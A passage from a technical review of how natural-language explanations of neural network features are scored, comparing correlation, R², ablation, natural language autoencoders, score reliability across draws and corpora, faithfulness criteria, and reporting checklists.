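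The link between the scores holds for calibrated predictions, from which the researchers removed bias and scale error before the test. It therefore does not show that those errors are harmless, although people sometimes use it to defend correlation.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations

Pearson correlation depends mostly on a feature's strongest activations. This would be reasonable if those activations also accounted for most of the feature's effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng tested this in 2024 on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each activated the neuron and added up the absolute changes.

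| Most activating images included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% matters over seven times as much as the average image, but together these images account for only 1.5% of the effect. MILAN, one of the methods compared, generates its explanations from just the top 15 images. In the last block, a tenth of the images account for 39% of the effect, so Oikarinen and Weng exaggerate when they describe the effect as spread quite evenly over all inputs. Their description is accurate for the first layer.

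Because correlation involves squaring, it can give strong activations more weight than their effect on the output justifies. Whether it does depends partly on how one measures the effect. In the earlier example, the feature has an activation of 1 on about 1% of tokens and 20 on one token in 10,000, and the strong tokens account for 80% of its variation. If the feature's effect on the output is proportional to its activation, those tokens account for only 17% of the effect. If the effect grows with the square of the activation, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence does for small changes, their share is 80% and correlation weights them correctly.

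The ResNet-50 figures also may not carry over to sparse autoencoders. Setting a sparse feature to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is already zero, so its whole measured effect comes from the few tokens on which it is active. Weak activations on those tokens could still matter a great deal. For neurons, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary reference point, because zero may never be a neutral value for the network. Other possible baselines are the mean, which ablation scoring uses, and the activation from a different input. With the mean as the baseline, inputs on which the neuron's activation is near its average would show almost no effect, and the shares in the table would probably change.

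### Reconstructing a whole activation from text

A text can also describe the network's entire internal state at one token, instead of one feature across many tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained pairs of language models to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector (a list of thousands of numbers from the residual stream) and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the vector from the text alone.

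The researchers first trained both models on summaries of texts by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They then trained the two together. The reconstructor learned to reduce the squared distance between its output and the real vector, and reinforcement learning favored whichever descriptions led to the smallest distance. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

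FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the real vector to its reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the real vector to the mean vector)

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is R² applied to vectors. The summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The argument about units mostly doesn't apply here, because the reconstructor learns from real activations how to convert words into numbers. It serves a similar purpose to calibration, but can learn a far more complicated conversion than a slope and an intercept.

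However, FVE measures agreement in direction only. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to a length of 1 before training. According to Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, the reconstructor in the released version also produces vectors of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is

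2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. A description therefore gets no credit for conveying how large the activation was overall. This is a much smaller omission than the ones in Pearson correlation. It gives up one number out of thousands, the relative sizes of all the others still have to be right, and adding a constant to every number would change the angle and lower the score.

### A good reconstruction from a false description

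A text can let the reconstructor recover the activation without being true. Suppose the verbalizer names a certain Korean chronicle whenever the input is about Korean history. The reconstructor can learn to produce a "Korean history" vector from the chronicle's title, even for inputs that never mention the chronicle. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

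*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Chalnev, 2026) reports that a related system's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the conversion to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions often made false claims about the input, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the models were not relying on a hidden code in the wording.

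*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks both whether removing each claim makes the reconstruction worse and whether the claim is true. All four combinations of results are possible, including a false claim that the reconstructor relies on.

Lek and colleagues report worse results. They had a language model compare each claim with the network's input text. Across four released autoencoders, the text did not support or contradicted between 76% and 93% of claims. Some of these claims may still be true, because a correct claim about what the network predicts next may have no support in the text so far. But others were clearly wrong. For an input that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different names, all incorrect.

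In autoencoders retrained on three models, FVE had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with an index that combines unsupported claims and writing defects. Both measures rose during training, which alone would produce a high correlation, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims. They do show that a rising FVE doesn't guarantee that descriptions are becoming more truthful. The descriptions were still informative. Given only a description from one of the released autoencoders, another model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

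A true statement can also fail to raise FVE. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it to left or right is informative, but those two directions average to zero, so the best reconstruction is no closer on average than it would be without the description. They propose training the reconstructor to model the range of activations that fit a description. In their experiments, this kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

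### Matching the values and explaining the behavior

If an explanation predicts every activation exactly, in the right units, its ablation score is 1 whatever the feature does, because the network receives the same numbers as before. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help the network count sentences. The explanation "periods" would get a perfect score in both cases, even though it doesn't specify which function the neuron has.

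Ablation scoring intervenes in the network, but it still tests a description of the inputs that activate a feature, giving more weight to inputs where errors affect the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests separately whether the described concept causes the network's behavior. *Beyond Top Activations* likewise treats explanations of what activates a neuron and explanations of its effects on the output as needing different evaluations. For the second kind, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring, which judges an explanation by the feature's effects. They find that intervention scoring can account for features that input-based scores miss.

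Researchers can test a causal claim by changing the concept and checking whether the behavior changes as the explanation implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a hungry animal. At the end of the first line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the vectors to the real activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The method worked only about half the time.

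They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, scaled to the original length. This changed the rhyme on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, but not on Opus 4.6. Replacement tests the reconstructed values more strictly than adding the difference between two reconstructions. Subtraction cancels any error the two share, such as a constant offset, and the researchers choose the strength of the push, so a wrong scale matters little. This may partly explain the different results, but the plan could also have been in another layer or spread over several tokens.

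Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. This increased odd answers more than a random push did. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, this is better evidence that the description had identified something the model was using. The result supports only the description's claim about the reward. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behavior, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

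## When the choice of measure changes the conclusion

In the invented ten-token example, simulator A ranks first by correlation and last by R². In published evaluations too, an explanation, a feature or a type of SAE can do well on one test and poorly on another. Sometimes this happens because the measures give high scores for different things. In other cases the test texts differ, or the scores are so noisy that repeating the same test could have reversed the result.

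### High scores, mediocre predictions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* is an early case. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere audited the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had released that year, limiting the audit to those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They sampled 300 of these explanations, which by their count numbered about 1,700 and covered the top 0.6% of neurons.

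They treated each explanation as a yes-or-no claim about when the neuron is active, and tested it with two sets of sentences:

1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron stayed inactive on the word, that lowered the explanation's precision.
2. The researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether it fit the explanation. Text that didn't fit lowered the recall.

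The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. About a third of the words that should have activated a neuron according to its explanation did not, and the explanation missed half of the text that did activate it. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contained information about their neurons.

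Some of the errors had a pattern. One neuron, explained as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to words like "major" and "enormous". Another was supposed to respond to days of the week, but it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". It missed some days that didn't follow "on". In most cases, though, the unexpected words had no clear connection to the explanation.

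The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. This is only weak evidence against the simulation score, because all 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Bland and Altman showed with their flow meters that a correlation shrinks when the sample covers only a small part of the range. A score could separate good explanations from bad ones overall and still be useless for ranking the top 0.6%.

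### How far the test texts explain the gap

The Stanford researchers attribute the gap to the ten excerpts behind each simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". As with "stop", the explanation is too broad, but it can still get a perfect correlation because the five random excerpts will seldom contain "2001". The audit takes its test words from the explanation, so "2001" would appear in about half the sentences.

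Different test texts are therefore a good explanation for the low precision. But the audit's sentences aren't typical either, because GPT-3.5 chose the words without regard to how often people use them. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001", the explanation would have a precision of 0.9 in ordinary text and 0.5 in the audit.

The low recall could arise even if both measures were computed on the same texts. Suppose that, out of 640 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on 20 tokens that fit its explanation, 1 on 20 tokens that don't, and 0 on the rest. A simulator that predicts 10 for the first 20 tokens and 0 for all others has a correlation of 0.995 but a recall of only 0.50, because the audit counts any activation above zero as active. The weak activations barely affect the correlation, but they count as much as the strong ones towards recall.

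The published averages can't show how much each cause contributed. Measuring that would require calculating both the correlation and F1 on both sets of texts.

### Swapping activations between prompts

The same researchers also tested whether the neurons play the role that their explanations suggest. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should complete with 2024. The test is to run the prompt again with the neuron set to the activation it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The researchers' tasks for GPT-2 XL covered several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places. One task was to name a country's capital. Each concept had two tasks, and each task had 256 pairs of prompts.

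Changing a single neuron did not have the predicted effect in any task tested, so the experiments changed groups of neurons within one layer or several consecutive layers and compared three ways of choosing the group. Neurons chosen by the simulation scores of their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except on tasks involving numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because they activated selectively on the relevant words did much better than either. In the first layer, the most selective 20% accounted for 80% of the effect.

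The result for single neurons is weak evidence about the explanations. If a network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, changing one of them will fail even if its description is perfect. The comparison of groups is stronger evidence, because it shows that the explanations did not reliably identify the neurons that mattered. However, selectivity is itself a measure of association between a neuron and a concept, and the researchers calculated it on the test prompts, which gave it an advantage over the explanations. Its success also shows that association can identify neurons with a causal role when it is measured on the right texts.

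### Scores that change from draw to draw

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 study from ETH Zürich, measured how much scores depend on choices unrelated to the feature. The researchers used SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and most experiments targeted about 250 features from each. They calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the explained concept, and the score is the AUPRC from ranking the texts by the feature's activation.

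They changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus, with two collections of mostly web text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and computer code
- the random draw, with five selections of ten texts from the feature's 100 most activating ones
- the explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation
- the SAE architecture, with three designs

For the first four, they calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC), here the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between features. Each table cell gives the figure for Pythia, then Apertus.

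| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A feature's simulation score in one draw barely predicted its score in the next. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another no more than expected by chance. One Pythia feature received the explanation "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of the five draws, with scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Since the explanation didn't change, the difference must come from the test texts or the simulator's predictions on them.

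These figures may not apply to the standard simulation score. The paper describes the score as a correlation over tokens, but the simulation prompt in its appendix has Gemini Flash return one number per text. A correlation over texts has far fewer data points than one over 640 tokens, and it doesn't measure whether the simulator found the right word. Correlations between unrelated series would have a standard deviation of 0.23 if each score used 20 texts, as the detection test does, and 0.33 if it used ten. The real scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35 within each draw, so chance could account for most of the apparent differences between features.

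The average simulation score on Pythia, however, was 0.52 in the third draw and −0.12 in the fifth, a difference far too large to be chance over more than 200 features. The averages on Apertus were almost the same, at 0.46 and −0.13. Something must have raised or lowered the scores of all features together. Perhaps the program picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100.

The ICC for random draws counts such shared shifts as unreliability. The consistency version excludes them, and a rough estimate of it from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs is about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The shared shifts explain why the ICCs were negative, but the scores are still very unreliable when the shifts are excluded.

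A low ICC can also occur when scores barely change between draws. The algebra feature had a detection score of 0.65 in all five draws, and the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Detection's scores were steady, but its ICC across draws was still low because nearly all the features scored about the same. There was little lasting variation between features, so detection doesn't distinguish them well.

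The high figures for wording may overstate how reliable the scores are, because the researchers scored the original explanation and its paraphrases on the same texts. Any luck in the choice of texts affected all four versions equally and counted as a lasting difference between features. Still, the figures show that the simulator responds to meaning more than to phrasing. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have raised the figures, but with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini the ICC for simulation on Pythia was still 0.80. Fuzzing is the exception, since rewording the explanations was enough to change how features ranked.

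Low ICCs across corpora partly reflect real differences, since a feature can have a clear meaning in code and none in Wikipedia articles. The researchers also wrote a new explanation for each corpus, so both the explanations and the texts changed. For one feature, the explanations for the Pile and C4 mentioned products, the one for code mentioned assembly-language comments, and the one for Wikipedia mentioned "disclosures, revelations, or directives." The feature scored about half as high on Wikipedia as on the Pile.

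### Whether the pipeline outweighs the architecture

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* mainly concludes that the four choices in the scoring pipeline together account for more variance than the SAE architecture. This held for all four scores on both models. The architecture accounted for between 0% and 3% of the variance, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. The table gives the shares for the simulation score on Pythia, with the lowest and highest average score for each source of variation.

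| What varied | Share of variance | Lowest and highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 50% | −0.12 and 0.52 |
| Corpus | 38% | 0.57 and 0.71 |
| Explainer | 5% | 0.74 and 0.75 |
| Wording | 4% | 0.63 and 0.67 |
| SAE architecture | 2% | 0.60 and 0.76 |

The two columns lead to different conclusions. The averages for the four corpora are close together, so a share of 38% must include changes in individual features' scores that cancel out in the averages. The architecture's share can't include such changes, because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another. Comparing the shares therefore means comparing changes in single scores with differences between averages of a few hundred scores, which are bound to be smaller.

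The variance shares are worrying for a researcher who wants to pick out the most interpretable features, but the averages are more relevant to one who compares SAEs by their average score. The architecture affected the averages slightly more than the corpus did, and much more than the explainer or the wording. Only the random draw, whose averages shifted strangely, had a larger effect.

The paper's own averages are better evidence for its conclusion. One SAE on Apertus averaged 0.67 on simulation in the explainer experiment but 0.49 in the wording experiment, with nominally the same corpus, explainer and scorer. Its average detection score rose from 0.62 to 0.70. Gaps this large between two runs of the same pipeline would make it hard to trust a comparison between SAEs from two different papers.

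### One pair of architectures, four verdicts

The three architectures were a standard SAE; a Matryoshka SAE, whose features form nested groups; and a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. The researchers compared them using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE scored lower than the standard SAE on simulation (d = −0.44). The gap was −0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing. The published averages imply that the Matryoshka SAE scored higher on detection (d ≈ 0.2). A paper that used only one of these scores could report that the Matryoshka SAE was clearly worse, about equal or slightly better.

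With a few hundred features per SAE, each d has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the gap in simulation scores is unlikely to be due to chance in which features were chosen. Noise in the fuzzing scores would also shrink a gap. If their reliability is 0.24, as it is across paraphrases, a real gap of −0.44 would shrink to about −0.22. That is still larger than a gap of 0.01, so the two scores probably measure different things.

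The conflict on Apertus looks worse, but it may have nothing to do with architecture. BatchTopK has the lowest average simulation score (0.51, compared with 0.68 and 0.64) but the highest average detection score (0.70, compared with 0.62 for both of the others). In the explainer experiment, however, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.67 and 0.62 on the two measures, almost the same as the Matryoshka SAE.

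### Why definitions of faithfulness disagree

More data would reduce the noise, but some disagreements would remain even with unlimited data. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Yale, proves this with a small example. The paper concerns explanations of a model's response to one input. These explanations either score the importance of each part of the input or select the important parts.

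In the example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four parts. Removing one part at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the parts, and three existing criteria assess them:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the importance of a part and the drop when that part is removed.
- Sufficiency is the drop when only the two most important parts remain.
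- Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two parts are removed.

| Importance of the four parts | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion, even though there is no measurement error. The paper argues everyone here agrees that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but they disagree about what the claim is. The numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 could be predictions of how far the score will drop, or only a way of naming the two parts that matter most.

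The paper rewrites eight criteria in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the results. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare predicted drops with real ones, but infidelity averages the squared errors while faithfulness correlation takes Pearson's r.

Infidelity and the correlation with the drops from removing single parts can reverse a ranking, as R² and the simulation score can. Suppose a fourth explanation doubles the first one's numbers to 24, 6, 4 and 2. Its infidelity is 39.5, the worst of the four, but its correlation with the drops is 1. The explanations in the second and third rows have correlations of −0.10 and −0.36.

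The paper proposes choosing the criterion according to what people will use the explanation for. Its case study is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, stating the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Equal division may fairly describe how the score arose, but it doesn't identify the most useful reasons to give an applicant who wants to improve the score.

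This analysis doesn't cover descriptions of features, which concern many inputs at once. Scoring them still involves the same three choices: which texts to use, how to compare each prediction with the real activation, and how to combine the comparisons into a coefficient. For features, too, the purpose of the scoring can settle some of these choices, such as whether the predicted values matter or only their order.

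### Agreement between scores, and with steering

Paulo and colleagues used several methods to score 800 explanations of SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Fuzzing scores had a much higher rank correlation with simulation scores than detection scores did. On 100 of the features, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with a stronger simulator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.75 for fuzzing and from 0.31 to 0.38 for detection.

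The simulator's mistakes therefore cause some, but not most, of the disagreement. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.38 means simulation and detection would put about 37% of pairs of features in opposite orders. One likely reason is that detection, unlike simulation, doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the right words within a text.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility* compared SAEs' detection accuracy with their usefulness for steering, which adds a feature's direction to a model's internal state to push its output toward a concept. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them on both measures. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.30 by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. So the SAE with the higher detection accuracy was also better for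 steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with the most active features.

The researchers then kept only the features that had a large effect on the model's next-token probabilities, which improved steering considerably. They report that the relationship with interpretability vanished after this selection (τ = −0.07). But they calculated this τ from each SAE's percentage improvement instead of its final steering score. An SAE that steers badly at first can improve by a large percentage and still steer worse than the others. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from the selection. Testing whether it predicts how well the SAE steers afterwards would require the final scores.

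### Sorting the conflicts by cause

Each cause of conflict has a different remedy. Adding texts reduces noise but doesn't help if the texts are of the wrong kind, and neither adding texts nor changing their kind reconciles two measures that give high scores for different things. The causes assigned in the table are judgments, and several of the conflicts have more than one cause.

| Conflict | Main cause | Reason |
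|---|---|---|
| A simulator leads in Pearson correlation but not in rank correlation | Measure | The predictions and texts are the same |
| GPT-2 XL explanations have high simulation scores but low recall | Probably the measure | Recall counts weak activations fully |
| The same explanations have low precision | Test texts | Ten excerpts rarely contain a misleading word |
| SAE features beat a network's own coordinates on top or random fragments, but not on a mixture | Test texts | The score is the same and only the fragments change |
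| One explanation scores 0.73 and −0.01 | Mostly noise | Only the draw changes |
| A Matryoshka SAE looks worse by simulation but not by fuzzing | Probably the measure, with some noise | The gap is too large for chance alone |
| Interpretable SAEs are often not the best for steering | Measure | Describing inputs and changing outputs are different tasks |

The simulator in the first row is Jev, which Chen compared with GPT-4. That comparison is the clearest case of a verdict changing only because the measure changed, but both of its coefficients measure association. None of these studies scored the same feature explanations with both Pearson's r and either R² or the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), so they provide no real example of the reversal that simulators A, B and C illustrate, and no evidence of how common it is.

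Such a comparison would take little work. OpenAI's release includes GPT-4's predicted activations, and Chen used them to reproduce the published correlation for each of 400 neurons almost exactly. One could also calculate R² and the CCC from these files after putting the predicted and real activations on a common scale.

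## What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should start by stating what people will use the explanations for. Someone searching a database for features that respond to legal terms needs explanations that pick out the right inputs, while someone putting predicted activations back into the network needs the predicted values to be accurate, and no single score measures both.

### Matching the measure to the use

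For each use, the table lists a main measure and a second measure that detects an error the main one can miss. The pairings follow from the arithmetic and experiments in earlier sections, but nobody has tested them as a set.

| Use of the explanation | Main measure | Companion | What the companion exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for features | AUPRC on ordinary text | Correlation on the same text | An explanation that fits only the weak activations |
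| Comparing explanation methods | Correlation on ordinary text | Correlation with shuffled explanations | Credit earned without using the explanation |
| Setting an alarm threshold | Share of alarms that are justified, and share of cases caught | False alarms per million tokens | Good results that depend on a selected sample |
| Standing in for a feature's values | R² on held-out text | Ratio of standard deviations | Predictions that vary too little |

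A search for features returns irrelevant ones if their explanations are too broad and misses relevant ones if their explanations are too narrow. AUPRC penalizes both errors and doesn't depend on the simulator's scale. Tests on texts that a language model writes to fit an explanation take fewer resources, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that they favor explanations that are too narrow, because the generated texts don't show what else activates the feature.

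When researchers use the same simulator to compare explanation methods, its general bias and scale error do not favor any method, so correlation is a reasonable main measure. The larger danger is that the test texts produce the score regardless of the explanation.

When a feature is used as an alarm, the feature predicts the concept, rather than the concept predicting the feature. This swaps the meanings of precision and recall, so it is safer to report in words what share of alarms are correct and what share of the concept's tokens set off the alarm. Suppose a concept appears on 50 tokens in a million, and the alarm goes off on 40 of them and on 0.1% of all other tokens. In a test where half the tokens contain the concept, 99.9% of alarms would be correct. In ordinary text, only about 4% would be correct, because the 40 correct alarms would come with about 1,000 false ones.

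If the predictions will replace real activations, the evaluator should calculate R² after the same conversion the user will apply, or on the raw predictions if the user will insert those. The ablation score is a useful further check because it gives more weight to errors that change the network's output.

### A full report for one feature

The three simulators from the ten-token example show what a report could look like. Suppose the evaluator calibrates them on those ten tokens and scores them on the earlier 1,000-token corpus, where only two tokens are active and C has ten false alarms.

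| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, r | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Bias | 1.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| R² of the raw predictions | −19.66 | 0.85 | −3.86 |
| R² after held-out calibration | 1.00 | 0.68 | −1.29 |
| Precision, counting predictions of 2 or more as active | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Recall at the same threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average absolute error on active tokens | 6 | 2 | 1 |
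| Average absolute error on inactive tokens | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Calibration raises A's R² from −19.66 to 1, so all of A's error is in the level and scale of its predictions. B finds the active tokens but gets their values wrong. C has the smallest error on active tokens and a tiny average error on inactive ones, but ten of the twelve tokens it picks out are inactive, which only its precision makes obvious.

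A plot of predicted against real values would show these patterns. A's points lie on a line that starts above the line of equality and rises twice as steeply. B's two active points lie on opposite sides of the line of equality. C's points with a predicted value of 5 form a horizontal row that includes silent tokens. Hundreds of points overlap at a real activation of 0, so the plot should show the number of tokens beside each cluster.

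A real report would also need confidence intervals, and two active tokens are far too few to estimate them. The usual method, the bootstrap, recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the data. If the evaluator resampled these 1,000 tokens individually, about 14% of the resamples would contain neither active token, and the correlation would be undefined in those.

### Errors when most values are zero

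With so many silent tokens, Bland and Altman's limits of agreement are again too narrow to be useful. For C, the limits are −0.95 and 1.05, although each false alarm is off by 5.

Cardiologists have a similar problem with the Agatston score, which measures calcium in the heart's arteries from a scan. In people without symptoms of heart disease, most scores are low and a few are very high. Andersen and Gerke (2022), in *Assessing Agreement When Agreement Is Hard to Assess*, reviewed 49 studies of how reproducible the score is. A third used logarithms to reduce the skew. Six reported how often two readings agreed on whether the score was zero. Only two produced limits on the difference between repeated measurements that fit the data well. Both used quantile regression to estimate limits that contain 95% of the differences and widen as the score increases.

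For features, agreement about zero is a poor choice because silent tokens dominate it, and C would score 99%. Quantile regression could describe how errors grow with the real activation, but it would miss C's false alarms. These affect only 1% of silent tokens, so the 95% limit at an activation of zero would be zero. The simplest replacement is to give separate errors for active and inactive tokens, as in the report above, along with precision to capture the false alarms.

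### A precedent from simulated surveys

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents already report several of these measures together. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had models predict how 1,392 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They gave each person a discernment score, the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. They reported the correlation and the average absolute error between the predicted and real scores.

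The method with the highest correlation did not have the lowest error. A model fine-tuned on 74 other respondents had a correlation of 0.37 and an error of 0.61. Asking a model without fine-tuning about one claim at a time gave a correlation of 0.31 and an error of 0.58. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so this reversal could be due to chance.

The results for conservatives show more clearly why both numbers are useful. The fine-tuned model's correlation was only 0.17 for this group, but its error was 0.61, the same as for everyone. Reporting only the error would have hidden the drop in correlation. With 215 conservatives, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.31, and some of the drop could be because conservatives differ less from one another.

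Choi and colleagues also used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) to test whether the simulated data preserved how twelve characteristics, such as age and skepticism, relate to discernment. They also reported how many relationships had the right sign and how large they were on average compared with the real ones. The fine-tuned model and a model prompted with a few real respondents as examples both got 11 of 12 signs right. The fine-tuned model's relationships averaged 1.28 times the real size, and its CCC was 0.85. The prompted model's relationships were closer to the real size, at 0.85 times, but its CCC was only 0.61. The signs and average sizes therefore don't explain the difference in CCC, but reporting the CCC's two factors, the ordinary correlation and C_b, would have explained it.

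### What existing checklists ask for

*Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) Were Proposed* (Kottner, Audigé and colleagues, 2011) set a reporting standard for such studies in medicine, with a checklist of 15 items. The checklist calls for estimates of both agreement and reliability (how well a measurement tells subjects apart) but doesn't prescribe particular coefficients.

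The two checklists from 2026 are specific to explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* asks for the corpus, the method of selecting activating texts, the number of random draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Chen recommends four checks:

1. Report the best score that a rule can get on the same test items without reading the explanation.
2. Cut text windows at random positions, and include the special token that marks the beginning of a text.
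3. In fuzzing, mark negative examples in the same pattern as positive ones.
4. Report the part of a simulation score that comes from variation within texts.

An evaluation should report whether it included the beginning-of-text token, because leaving it out can badly distort the activations. When Chen recalculated activations on Neuronpedia's snippets without the token, their median correlation with the stored activations was 0.08. Including the token raised it to 0.98.

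| What to report | GRRAS | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the test cases were chosen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model or person doing the scoring | Yes | No | No |
| Number of repeated measurements or draws | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistical uncertainty or stability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both reliability and agreement | Yes | No | No |
| A score obtained without the explanation | No | No | Yes |
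| Detailed results, for example online | Yes | No | No |

Neither of the newer lists includes bias, scale error, or the formula used for R². *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also omits the simulator, which its experiments held fixed. Evaluators should report that too.

The stability check in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also sets a lenient standard for the overlap between top-ranked features. Researchers repeat the evaluation, by default with new random draws, and must find an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and at least twice the overlap expected by chance. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so two lists with a single feature in common would pass the overlap test. That is too weak a standard for choosing individual features to study. For comparing the average scores of two methods, it is more relevant to report how much those averages change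 from draw to draw.

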